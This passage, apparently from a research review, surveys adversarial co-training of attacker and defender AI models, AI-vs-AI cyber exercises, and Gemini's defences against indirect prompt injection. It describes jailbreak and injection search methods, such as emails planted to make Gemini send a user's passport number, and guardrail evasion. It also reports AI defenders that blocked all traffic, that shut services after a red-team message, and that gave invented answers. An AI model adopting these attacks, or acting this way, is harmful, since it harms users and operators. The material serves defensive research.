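Without training on ordinary conversation, Self-RedTeam made the models noticeably worse to talk to. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4o, the 14B model's score fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Training only the defender lowered it to 22.5%, so the adapting attacker was not the main cause. With self-play but no private reasoning, the score was 37.7%, which suggests that the required reasoning format caused much of the drop.

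Adding ordinary conversation to the training raised the 14B model's score to 38.1%, but some of the protection disappeared. The attack success rate rose from 27.2% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak and from 4.0% to 10.6% on DAN. The model also followed detailed instructions less reliably, meeting all the requirements of 74% of test prompts, compared with 80% before safety training. Its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

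Llama lost more of its usefulness. Even with the conversation practice, its AlpacaEval score fell from 24.7% to 21.4%. Self-play without private reasoning taught it to refuse almost half of the innocent prompts that looked like attacks. It had answered 98% of them before training, and it answered 94% after training with the full method. Dropping the private reasoning therefore looks attractive for the 14B Qwen model, which had low attack success and good conversation without it, but would have made Llama much less useful.

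CoDeL's agent became more useful on the tasks that Yang and colleagues measured. The share of AgentDojo tasks it completed without an attack rose from 63.2% to 77.9%, compared with 70.4% for the version trained against a frozen attacker. Without the separate points for progress, the share was only 57.4%. But the agent had also practised on successful examples of similar tasks, which would have improved its score even without attacks. Yang and colleagues did not report how the training affected unrelated work, which is where Self-RedTeam's drawbacks appeared.

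## Do repeated rounds settle, go in circles or stall?

In co-training, each side often learns mainly from the opponent's latest version, which may be replaced in the next round. The two-filter game shows what can happen when each side plays its best response to the other's last move.

Suppose the defender starts with filter B. The attacker and the defender then take turns.

| Latest move | Filter | Attack | Attack success rate |
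|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker chooses a | B | a | 70% |
| Defender switches to A | A | a | 10% |
| Attacker switches to b | A | b | 80% |
| Defender switches back to B | B | b | 20% |

The attacker's best move is now to return to attack a, which restores the first row, and the four rates repeat for as long as both sides play this way. The rates are 70% and 80% when measured after the attacker's moves, and 10% and 20% after the defender's. Neither side has improved, since each still has the same two options. A developer who tests every new filter on the day of its release will always measure one of the low rates and could report success indefinitely.

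The four rates average 45%, which is also the value of the game when both sides randomise. The two figures match by coincidence, because the cycle uses each attack half the time and that is also the attacker's best mix in this game. If attack a succeeded against filter B 30% of the time instead of 70%, the cycle would run 30%, 10%, 80%, 20% and average 35%. The value of that game is only 27.5%, because the defender should use filter A for one request in eight, while the cycle uses it half the time.

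The average is also correct only if every stage lasts equally long. If the attacker needs a day to respond and the defender needs a month, the success rate will be 70% or 80% almost all the time, and the average will be close to 75%. The defender would then do better to keep filter B permanently and accept a 70% success rate, because each switch to A stops the current attack but exposes the defender to a worse one.

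Some games settle, but a stable success rate is no evidence that the defence is good. In the earlier variant where attack a succeeds against an improved filter B only 15% of the time, play reaches filter B and attack b within a few moves and stays there, with the attack succeeding 20% of the time. In the variant where both filters are weak against b, play also settles, but the attack succeeds 70% of the time.

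### Why average play can settle while current play circles

A best response to the last move ignores everything that happened before it. Other learners take the whole history into account, and theorists often judge them by their regret, which is how much better a player would have done with the best single choice in hindsight. If the defender uses filter *x*ₜ and the attacker uses attack *y*ₜ in round *t*, the attacker's regret is

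max over *y* of [average of *f*(*x*ₜ, *y*)] − average of *f*(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ)

In one pass through the four-step cycle, the attacker averages 45%. Against the same filters in the same order, using only attack a would have averaged 40% and using only attack b 50%, so the attacker's regret is 5 percentage points. The defender has no regret, because using either filter throughout would also have given 45%. A no-regret learner's regret shrinks to zero or below over time, whatever the opponent does.

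When two no-regret learners play a zero-sum game, their average play approaches an equilibrium. Suppose the success rate has averaged *r* so far and each side's regret is at most *ε*.

- No single attack would have averaged more than *r* + *ε* against the defender's past filters. A defender who now draws filters at random in those same proportions can therefore hold any attack to *r* + *ε*.
- No single filter would have held the attacker's past attacks below *r* − *ε*. An attacker who draws attacks in those proportions can therefore secure at least *r* − *ε*.

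The value of the game must lie between these two figures. As *ε* shrinks, *r* approaches the value, and each side's past proportions come closer to an equilibrium strategy.

The strategies in use at any one moment may never settle. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a family of no-regret methods called Follow the Regularized Leader. The "leader" is the option with the best record so far, not the side that moves first. Each player shifts probability towards options that have done well, while a penalty term discourages putting all of it on one option. The paper proves that, in two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both sides use all their options, almost every course of play keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point.

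The two-filter game meets this condition. While the attacker uses attack a more than half the time, the defender shifts towards filter A. Once A's share passes 5/12, attack b becomes the better choice and the attacker shifts towards it. The defender then moves back towards B, the attacker moves back towards a, and the probabilities circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it. In the proof, a quantity similar to a distance from the equilibrium stays constant as the players learn. The proof also shows that a cluster of starting points never contracts to a single point, as it would if play converged.

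If the game's only equilibrium is a pair of fixed choices, these learners converge to it. In games between the two extremes, they gradually abandon the options that no equilibrium uses and keep circling among the rest. Mertikopoulos and colleagues treat learning as a continuous process in which each player knows how all its options would have done. Retraining a language model takes large steps with much less information, so it could follow a different path.

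A developer who co-trains a defender and releases the final version may therefore be releasing one version from a repeating cycle. To get the protection of the average, the developer would have to keep earlier versions and choose between them at random, without revealing which one is in use. Keeping a record for every option is also impossible when the options are all the texts an attacker could write. Benford and Lehre point out that most methods for finding an equilibrium have this limitation. Co-evolutionary algorithms avoid it by searching at random, but they have fewer guarantees. Benford and Lehre worked out when such an algorithm will reliably keep an equilibrium it has found.

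### How co-evolution fails

A co-evolutionary algorithm usually keeps two populations of programs. It scores each program by its results against the other population, then copies the best scorers with random changes to produce the next generation. In an early success in 1990, Daniel Hillis evolved procedures for sorting 16 numbers in as few comparisons as possible. With randomly generated test lists, his best procedure needed 64 comparisons. When he let the test lists evolve to expose the procedures' faults, the best one needed 61, one more than the best procedure known.

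*Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) reviews what can go wrong. Many of the problems arise because the scores are relative, so a rising score can mean that one side has improved or that its opponents have become worse. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) adds that even the ranking of programs within a population can change drastically as their opponents change.

One of these problems is cycling. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, describe contests in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A population in such a contest can improve at every step against its current opponents and still end up where it started. Cartlidge gives the natural example of the side-blotched lizard, whose males have three ways of getting mates. Blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated ones, which try to mate in secret. Orange-throated males overpower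 the blue ones but hold territories too large to guard against the yellow ones. Over six years, biologists saw the shares of the three types rise and fall in turn.

Programs can also forget. They score points only for beating current opponents, so they can lose abilities that worked against earlier ones. Parasites seem to do this too. National Geographic's *Mud time capsules show evolutionary arms race between host and parasite* reports that a researcher named Decaestecker revived dormant water fleas and bacteria from layers of lake mud, each covering two to four years. Bacteria from a flea's own period infected it more successfully than bacteria from earlier or later periods. One would expect earlier bacteria to do worse if the bacteria had been improving, but the later bacteria had apparently lost some of their ability to infect older fleas as they adapted to newer ones.

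An AI defender that trains only on this month's attacks could become vulnerable again to last year's. But in nine rounds of retraining the Go program KataGo, each new version still usually beat the earlier attackers.

The water fleas also illustrate the Red Queen hypothesis, which the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973. It holds that organisms must keep evolving just to maintain their fitness relative to others that are evolving too. If the hypothesis applied to an AI exercise, the attack success rate could stay flat while both sides improved rapidly. It could also stay flat because both sides had stopped learning, or because they were going in circles and the tester always measured at the same point in the cycle.

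### When one side always wins

Co-training can also stall when one side becomes too strong. Suppose a training program has to choose between two updates to a defender that faces ten attackers. If one update stops three of them and the other stops one, the first is better. If all ten attackers beat both versions, the updates get the same score, so the program has no basis for choosing. Cartlidge calls this disengagement. Selection no longer favours any particular change, so the populations of attackers and defenders both drift at random.

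The process tends to reinforce itself. An attacker that beats most but not all defenders is useful for training because its results separate the better defenders from the worse ones. But it scores lower than an attacker that beats everyone, so the algorithm copies it less, and the most informative attackers disappear. The risk is greater if one side has the easier task. In simulated pursuit, for example, escaping is often easier at first than catching.

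Language models can run into the same problem. Self-RedTeam compares each attacker's reward only with those of other attackers. If the defender refused every attack, the part of the reward that depends on the outcome would be the same for all of them and would give the attacker no information about which approach came closest. A success rate near zero late in co-training could therefore mean that the defender has become very strong, or that the attacker stopped learning earlier.

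Both sides can also stop improving while the score matches that of the best outcome. Ficici and Pollack discussed this problem, called a mediocre stable state, in 1998. Cartlidge's example is a game in which one population produces coin tosses and another predicts them. At the best outcome, the tosses are random and every predictor guesses heads or tails with equal probability, so predictors are right half the time. They are also right half the time if half of them always guess heads and the other half always guess tails. A predictor drawn at random from this group for each toss would do as well as a random guesser, but any single predictor would lose every toss to an opponent who knew which side it always guessed.

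### Keeping old opponents

Researchers usually counter forgetting and cycling by keeping earlier opponents and continuing to train against them. Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in 1994 and tested each one against the best of the previous generation. Floreano and Nolfi later used the best opponents from the last ten generations. Rosin's 1997 Hall of Fame keeps the best program from every generation, and new programs play against a sample of these as well as their current opponents.

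An archive changes the outcome of the two-filter game. Suppose each side responds to the average of all the opponent's past choices instead of only the latest, a method called fictitious play that George Brown proposed in 1951. The defender then uses filter A whenever attack a makes up more than half of past attacks, and the attacker uses attack a whenever filter A makes up less than 5/12 of past filters. Both sides keep switching, but the shares in the archives approach the equilibrium.

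But the archive keeps growing. After 100 rounds, the newest opponent is only one of 100, so a program gains little by learning to beat it. Cartlidge notes that co-evolution with a very large archive becomes similar to training against a fixed set of tests, and can get stuck in the same way. Olsson's 2001 version slows this growth by adding a program only if it beats every current and archived opponent. It also freezes one side until the other finds such a program. This gives the side with the harder task more time to learn, which should suit attacker-defender contests because the two tasks are rarely equally hard.

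An archive of similar opponents adds little, so other remedies change how results are scored. In 1995, Rosin and Belew introduced a rule that splits one point per opponent among all the programs that beat it. An attack earns the whole point if it is the only one to beat a defender, and a tenth of a point if it is one of ten that do. A similar rule might counter the narrowing of attacks in Tava's experiments.

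To prevent disengagement, Rosin also proposed giving an attacker that beats every defender the same score as one that loses once. Under this rule, attackers still gain by winning nearly all the time. Cartlidge's method, reduced virulence, gives the highest score to attackers that win often but not always, and it worked better than Rosin's in Cartlidge's experiments. Such rules make sense only during training, because an exercise that used them to report risk would underweight the most dangerous attackers.

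### Training against mixtures of earlier strategies

An archive does not determine how much each old opponent should count. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues addressed this with Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which they introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The method repeats three steps:

1. Play every saved attacker against every saved defender and record the results in a table.
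2. Treat the table as a small game and calculate an equilibrium, which gives a mixture of saved strategies for each side.
3. Train a new attacker against the defenders' mixture and a new defender against the attackers' mixture, then save both.

The next table applies PSRO to the two-filter game, starting with only filter B and attack b.

| Stage | Saved filters | Saved attacks | Equilibrium success rate |
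|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | b | 20% |
| After one round | B | a, b | 70% |
| After two rounds | A, B | a, b | 45% |

In the first round, the attacker adds attack a, while the defender adds nothing because the filter it already has is its best response to b. In the second, the defender adds filter A in response to a. Both sides then mix their options at the equilibrium odds, and neither can improve its result by adding a new strategy. If each side instead trained only against the opponent's newest strategy, PSRO would become the plain best-response training that produced the cycle.

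*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) explains that in two-player zero-sum games, the mixtures approach an equilibrium of the full game as long as PSRO keeps adding new strategies. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) says the guarantees do not extend to other games. An exercise where the defender also scores points for being useful to ordinary users would be one of those other games, unless the attacker loses exactly what the defender gains.

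Step 3 is another weak point. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and may still not find a good response. If the attacker's training misses a weakness, the table will not reflect it, and the calculated equilibrium will make the defender look safer than it is. Filling in the table also takes a lot of computing. With 100 saved versions on each side, adding one attacker and one defender creates 201 new pairings, each of which may need many games. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the method's largest use of computing and proposes a way to avoid them.

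Finally, PSRO's answer is a mixture, so a provider that deploys only the best-looking defender loses the guarantee.

The best-known large-scale use of past opponents is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached Grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. DeepMind trained it in a league of current and past versions. The main agents played against the whole league, and more often against the opponents they found hardest. Other agents, called exploiters, only had to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Saved copies of the exploiters joined the league so that the main agents would learn to deal with those weaknesses. The exploiters address a limitation of simple archives, which cover only the weaknesses that earlier opponents happened to exploit.

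### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested how past opponents affect programs written by a language model. The test used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share a simulated computer memory with 8,000 cells. Each warrior tries to keep running and to crash the others, for example by overwriting their instructions. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote new warriors and modified existing ones. The search kept the best warrior of each behavioural type so that one approach could not crowd out the others.

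The researchers first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 search steps per opponent. Against 96.3% of the human-written warriors, at least one evolved warrior won or tied. But each evolved warrior defeated or tied only 27.9% of them on average, because most had mainly learned to deal with the opponent they trained against.

The second experiment had 96 runs, each starting from a different human warrior. In every round, the language model evolved a new warrior to fight the champions of earlier rounds, and the winner joined them as the next champion. The researchers varied how many recent champions the new warrior had to face, from one to ten. They then tested each warrior one-on-one against 317 human warriors and measured its generality, the share of them it defeated or tied.

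Average generality rose over the rounds regardless of how many past champions the warriors faced, so even training against only the latest champion gave some protection against unfamiliar opponents. One of the warriors the researchers picked as examples defeated or tied with about 85% of the human ones. This is encouraging for repeated rounds, because the only human warrior used in a run's scoring was the one the run started from.

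The number of past champions had a larger effect on cycling. Kumar and colleagues counted every set of three warriors in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. There were 77% fewer of these cycles with ten past champions than with one.

Warriors from different runs also became more alike in how they performed against the human opponents, though their code stayed as varied as before. This convergence was weak and visible only across many runs. Within each run, performance changed less each round. Part of this slowdown comes from the archive, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opposition. The slowdown therefore doesn't show that the warriors were close to a strategy no opponent could beat.

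### What a symmetric game leaves out

Every warrior in Core War can use the same instructions and has the same goal. In a one-on-one battle, either side could use the other's program, so at equilibrium they must do equally well. The game therefore can't show whether more rounds help attackers more than defenders. In the two-filter game, by contrast, the 45% depends on the filters and attacks available, and a different set could heavily favour either side.

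Core War also combines attack and defence in one score. The best warriors tended to run many copies of their process at once, which makes them hard to eliminate because an opponent has to stop every copy. A warrior can become more general by surviving better, by destroying opponents more efficiently, or both, and the share of opponents it defeats or ties with does not show which.

Progress may also be easier in a symmetric game. Each round of *Digital Red Queen* started its search from the previous champions, so the starting programs were about as strong as their opponents. An attacker cannot start from a copy of the defender's filter. If it falls far behind, all its attacks may fail, leaving it nothing to learn from. An exercise with separate roles would also need an archive for each side and a decision on how much training each side gets between rounds.

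Kumar and colleagues suggest that methods like theirs could test real systems automatically before deployment. The search for new attacks might work there too, but a deployed defender, unlike a warrior, must also keep serving legitimate users.

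## What have cyber exercises with AI on both sides found?

Organisers of cyber exercises often score defenders for keeping services running for users as well as for keeping attackers out. Many of these exercises are capture-the-flag contests, in which an attacker proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag.

### Machines that could read each other's patches

The first large contest between machines took place before language models could do this work. On 4 August 2016, seven automated systems competed in Las Vegas for nearly $4 million in the final of the *Cyber Grand Challenge*, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA (2016) named Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, the top-scoring machine. The final lasted almost ten hours and used custom software that, according to DARPA, nobody had analysed before. Each machine had to find flaws in this software, patch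 its own copies and attack its rivals' copies, so every competitor could adapt as both attacker and defender throughout.

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, call the scoring algorithm the "key driving force" behind any contest of this kind. According to fuzyll, in *The Only Winning Move*, the live broadcast showed two contradictory formulas, but a brochure for the event gave this one for each program in each round:

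score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

The organisers then added up the scores across all programs and rounds. Because the formula multiplies its three factors, a program with no availability scored zero in that round, however secure it was.

The machines also had to process the programs that their rivals submitted. *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), by Legitimate Business Syndicate, the group that ran the capture-the-flag contest at the hacking conference DEF CON, calls this "consensus evaluation". A worked example by the same group (2016) shows how such a rule affects play. One team submits a patched program in round 21, and two rivals download it. One rival has already fixed the same flaw in its own unfinished patch, but the other team's version runs faster and uses less memory. The rival submits that version instead, because teams also earn points for efficiency. Patching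 also has a drawback, apparently a round without service while the new program is installed.

The rule made early patching less attractive. Suppose 20 rounds remain and a team has found a flaw that it is using against its rivals. A round is worth 100 points, or 150 while the team's own attack works, and a successful attack on the team halves its score. The team loses one full round when it installs a patch. If rivals can copy the patch, the team's own attack stops working two rounds later. The table gives the team's total over the 20 rounds.

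| Team's choice | Rivals never use the flaw | Rivals use it every round |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Patch that stays secret | 2,850 | 2,850 |
| Patch that rivals can copy | 2,000 | 2,000 |

With these invented numbers, a secret patch is worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that rivals are using the flaw. If rivals can copy the patch, the chance must be above two-thirds, because they don't have to write their own and can compare the old and new programs to find the flaw. A team that expects others to find the flaw soon should still patch at once, but one that thinks it alone knows about the flaw has good reason to wait.

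### Did patching keep attackers out?

Language-model agents have since played a similar two-sided contest. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each on the training platform Hack The Box. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable computers. Each team had one agent defending its own computer and another attacking the opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its computer, while the attacking agent started with only the opponent's network address. Both could change their approach during the match.

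With two teams in each match, there were 46 attacks and 46 defences.

| Outcome | Number | Share of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Attacker captured a user's flag | 6 | 13.0% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and had no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders patched a flaw about twice as often as attackers gained access, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.02). The difference was no longer significant under two stricter standards, one of which required defenders to also keep every service running. Defenders often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and broke something in the process.

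Balassone and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that AI favours attackers, but the sample is too small to show that the two sides are equal. Attackers gained initial access 13 percentage points more often than defenders achieved complete defence, the strictest standard, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 4-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers. The comparison also holds defenders to this stricter standard while still counting initial access as success for attackers. If attackers had to capture a flag, their success rate would be 13.0%, close to the 15.2% for complete defence.

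In the published match results, attackers got into 8 of the 25 computers whose defenders had patched a flaw and 5 of the 21 whose defenders had not, so patching brought no visible protection. Some patches may have come too late or fixed a flaw that the attacker wasn't using. Computers with obvious flaws may also have attracted both more patches and more break-ins, so the figures don't show that patching was useless. The 54.3% measures how often defenders patched a flaw, not how often they kept an attacker out.

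People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and the attacking agents needed help with a networking tool, so the matches were not fully autonomous. Twelve of the 23 matches ended in a draw, and only 3 of the 11 wins came from capturing flags. Longer matches might have favoured the attackers, who often ran out of time partway through a break-in.

### Hardening a system after every attack

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RvB*, tested whether a defender does better when it can respond to each attack. The target was a pharmacy management web application with ten known vulnerabilities. In each round, a red agent attacked the application and wrote a report identifying the faulty file, the faulty code and the cause. A blue agent read the report, examined the source code and wrote a patch, with up to three more tries if the first failed. Both agents used Gemini 3.0 Flash. In the next round,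 the red agent saw the patched application but not the blue agent's reasoning.

A defence counted as successful only if the attack failed and the application still worked. The success rate over five rounds was 60%, 60%, 80%, 80% and 90%, a rise from six successful defences to nine across ten vulnerabilities. A comparison system, in which agents worked together to secure the application without an attacker, reached 70%.

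The larger difference was in damage to the service. None of the blue agent's patches broke the application, while the comparison system blocked the attack but broke the service in up to 60% of the test cases. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the red agent's precise reports, which gave the blue agent less reason to change unrelated code. This is plausible, but then much of the benefit could have come from knowing where the flaws were. A control in which the blue agent received ordinary bug reports would show whether it needed an opponent.

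The researchers reset both agents between rounds, so neither learned from one round to the next, and only the patched application carried over. The running total of different successful attacks rose from five to seven by the third round and then stayed there. Huang and colleagues also cite this rise as a sign that the red agent improved, but a running total cannot fall.

In a second experiment, the red agent rewrote harmful requests to get them past a guardrail, a filter that screens requests to a chat model. It had up to 30 attempts at each of about 20 goals. After each round, the blue side added rules based on the attacks that had worked. From the first round to the fifth, the share of goals that the red agent failed to reach rose from 0% to 45%, and the average number of attempts per success rose from 1.1 to 11.1.

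The guardrail used in the fifth round blocked 94.7% of the attacks recorded in the first round, but new attacks against it still achieved 55% of the attacker's goals. As in the Go experiments, replaying old attacks made the defender look much stronger than it was against an attacker who could search again. However, the extra attempts needed to search again would help a provider that bans users after repeated failures.

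### What AI defenders achieved on larger networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for security exercises. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI attacker's results on several such networks with and without an AI defender. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, the company that led the research.

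The paper's summary reports as its main result that attacker success fell "to 0–55%". *Synthetic APTs*, a follow-up by the same group (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), describes the result as a reduction "by 0–55%". These are different claims, and neither fits all the results. "Success" here measures how much of a network the attacker captured in a single battle, so it is not an attack success rate in the usual sense.

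| Network and defence | No defender | Claude defends | alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 computers, one defended | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 6 computers, all defended | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 computers, one defended | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 18 to 20 of 30 |
| 30 computers, all defended | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Enterprise network | 11 of 13 computers | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
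| Military network | 16 computers | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

With a defender present, the attacker's success therefore ranged from 0% to 85%, and the reduction ranged from none to complete. The 55% figure probably comes from the enterprise network, where 6 of 11 computers is 55%. The military total of 16 includes computers outside the 15 the exercise was meant to cover.

Defending a single computer made little difference on the 30-computer network, because the attacker could get in the same way through nine others. Defending every computer stopped the attacker completely, but the defenders set the firewalls to drop connections by default, which made every server unreachable. The score counted only flags, so the defenders got a perfect result even though nobody could use the network. Under the standard Balassone and colleagues applied to the 15-minute matches, this would have been a failure.

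On the enterprise and military networks, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker. It had a map of the network, administrator passwords for all the computers and access to the monitoring tools. The attacker started with a few addresses and had to discover everything else. Both sides could then adapt to each other for hours. The attacker couldn't see what the defender had done during the head start, so it had to find out by probing, and each probe could reveal it to the defender.

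The results come from few runs and depend on which ones are compared. The researchers ran the attacker twice on the undefended enterprise network. It compromised 11 computers in just over four hours in one run, and 6 in about five hours in the other, during which several workstations crashed. With Claude defending, it again compromised 6. The reported 45% reduction compares this with the undefended run in which it compromised 11. The attacker also needed over 12 hours against the defender, which is somewhat better evidence of an effect, but this too comes from a single run.

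The comparison on the military network was even less equal. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over the network. Undefended sessions of four and ten hours each ended with the attacker controlling only three computers. The researchers stopped the defended exercises after about seven hours with Claude and less than five with alias2-mini. A fairer estimate is therefore that, over that time, the defender reduced the number of computers the attacker controlled from about three to none.

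Claude contributed to this result by detecting the attacker after 32 minutes and blocking it 16 minutes later. alias2-mini never noticed the attacker, and it installed its firewall rules on its own computer instead of the ones under attack. The network's existing strong passwords and limits on login attempts were enough to stop the break-in. The attacker also made far more noise than it should have under its instructions to be stealthy, so a quieter one might have escaped detection by Claude too.

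The follow-up, *Synthetic APTs*, supports the idea that the network mattered more than the defender. It describes 20 further exercises on the same two kinds of network, with the attacker imitating five real hacking groups and either Claude or alias2-mini defending. The attacker broke into the enterprise network in all 10 exercises, taking over between 2 and 12 computers. All 10 on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate, whichever model was defending.

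### When the defender's response helps the attacker

In the first enterprise exercise, Claude, the defender, sensibly reset the passwords for the whole network but left the factory passwords on the monitoring tools, which had recorded its password-changing commands. The attacker logged in to those tools, found one of the new administrator passwords in the recorded commands and used it to take control of the network.

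In another exercise, the attacker and defender shared a computer, and the attacker found a file containing the defender's instructions and passwords. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then moved the two agents to separate computers. Such information can decide a match, so organisers need to check whether either side can see anything it wasn't meant to see.

An attacker can also use false information to exploit a defender's willingness to respond. In March 2026, an all-AI team joined eight student teams at the Western Regional Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where each team had to keep a network running for two days while a red team attacked it. Two Anthropic research fellows entered the AI team of 30 to 40 Claude agents. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026) is a first-hand account by a red team member. The red team had about 30 people over the two days. They directed the attack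 themselves, and some used Swarnam, a group of Claude agents that Qweary had built to help with attacks.

The AI team came fifth of nine. It did worse than most student teams at keeping services running and limiting the damage from attacks. Qweary estimated that the AI team answered more of the organisers' business tasks than all the other teams combined, but the organisers judged more than half of its answers nonsensical, invented or incomplete.

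On the second day, the AI team printed a letter to the red team boasting of the intrusions it had found. One was a decoy account that Qweary had planted to distract from better-hidden ways in. The red team replied that the agents should look more closely at their own services and files. Soon afterwards, another attacker took down the AI team's router. When the network came back, the agents began restoring their services but then shut some down again, apparently because they believed the red team had compromised them. They eventually corrected the mistake, but lost a good deal of time.

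The order of events suggests that the red team's message caused the shutdowns, but Qweary doesn't provide logs that would confirm it, and the router failure may have contributed. Qweary also built the attack tool, so it had an interest in the outcome. Even so, the episode points to the risk that an attacker can influence the actions of a defender that acts on everything it reads, which a contest without messages between the sides wouldn't reveal.

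The attackers also learned about the defenders in ways the organisers may not have planned. According to Qweary, one red-team member took the access keys for Claude from the blue teams' computers and used them to read the teams' chats with it. An attacker who can read these chats may know what the defenders intend to do before they do it.

### Did either side learn from one match to the next?

Both sides could adapt during most of these exercises, but none tested whether both improved over repeated matches against each other. The Cyber Grand Challenge came closest, because machines could carry what they had learned about a program into later rounds. But it was a single tournament, so it can't show how the machines would have changed before a rematch.

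A few of the 15-minute matches were accidental repeats. Balassone and colleagues report three, but their results table shows four computers used twice. Attackers gained access in 2 of 8 attempts the first time and in none of 8 the second, while defenders patched a flaw in 7 of 8 cases both times. These numbers are too small to show a trend, and the study wasn't designed for agents to carry lessons from one match to another.

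The enterprise exercises in *Synthetic APTs* show what repeated adaptive rounds could reveal. In 8 of the 10, the attacker took over the defender's tool for managing computers and used it to control the network. The researchers deployed a new defender for each exercise, so the ten exercises repeated much the same contest. A defender that remembered its first defeat could have secured this tool before the next exercise. The attacker would then have had to find another route, and the researchers could have measured how long that took and whether the defender's advantage lasted.

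Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that exercises with AI on both sides will stay challenging as models improve, because both sides will benefit. Their experiments don't test this. They used the same attacker model in every defended exercise. Replacing Claude with the smaller model as defender made a large difference on one network and none on the others, so better models could help one side more than the other, depending on the network. They also gave the defender a 30-minute head start in every defended exercise on the enterprise and military networks. They call the head start critical to successfully defending the military network, but they never ran that exercise without it.

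## What happens when the defences of deployed AI systems are repeatedly updated?

None of the cyber exercises let a defender carry lessons from one match into the next, but companies that offer AI systems to the public do this routinely. They find an attack, retrain the model or add a safeguard, and release a new version. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has published attack success rates from before and after such changes, while OpenAI has mostly described how it makes the changes.

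### Eight defences for Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested Gemini in conversations that contained a private detail, such as the user's passport number. The attacker plants an instruction in an email or calendar event sent to the user. The user then asks Gemini for a summary, and the attack succeeds if Gemini uses a tool to send the attacker the private detail. The attacker can't see the conversation, so the researchers fitted each attack text to one set of invented conversations and scored it on others. Each text had one attempt per conversation, and the rates below are the share of attempts that succeeded for the best text found.

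The attacks used three search methods. In TAP, a language model rewrites candidate texts and keeps those that bring Gemini's response closest to the tool call the attacker wants. In Actor Critic, one model proposes texts and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will comply. Beam Search adds random fragments of text and keeps those that raise this probability.

The researchers first searched for attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.0 and tested them against eight defences. They then repeated the search with each defence in place.

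| Defence | Best attack fitted to the undefended model | Best attack re-fitted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Rewording the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning placed after the untrusted text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini checks for an injection itself | 44.2% | 66.2% |
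| Classifier that sees the untrusted text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier that sees the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Re-fitting the attacks raised the best success rate against six defences and lowered it against two. The attacker can still use the old attacks, so the higher figure in each row is the better estimate of the risk. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the search for attacks poor feedback without being much harder to break, as had happened with image classifiers. A tester who tried only re-fitted attacks would think the classifier that saw the untrusted text was fairly good, even though an old attack beat it 68.2% of the time.

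The warning and the last classifier did best, but the researchers think these results may depend on the test being so simple, since the attacker needs only one extra tool call. The warning also tells Gemini not to reveal private information, which is a problem when a user wants it to send a passport number to a travel agent.

### Retraining Gemini on successful attacks

For Gemini 2.5, DeepMind used its search methods to produce thousands of successful attacks. It paired each attack with a response that ignored the injected instructions and did what the user had asked, then trained the model on these pairs. The training covered the email tool but not the calendar tool.

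The researchers then tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks fitted to Gemini 2.0. These attacks had succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0, but succeeded 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. When the researchers reran the attack searches on Gemini 2.5, the improvement was much less consistent.

| Tool and search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
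| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

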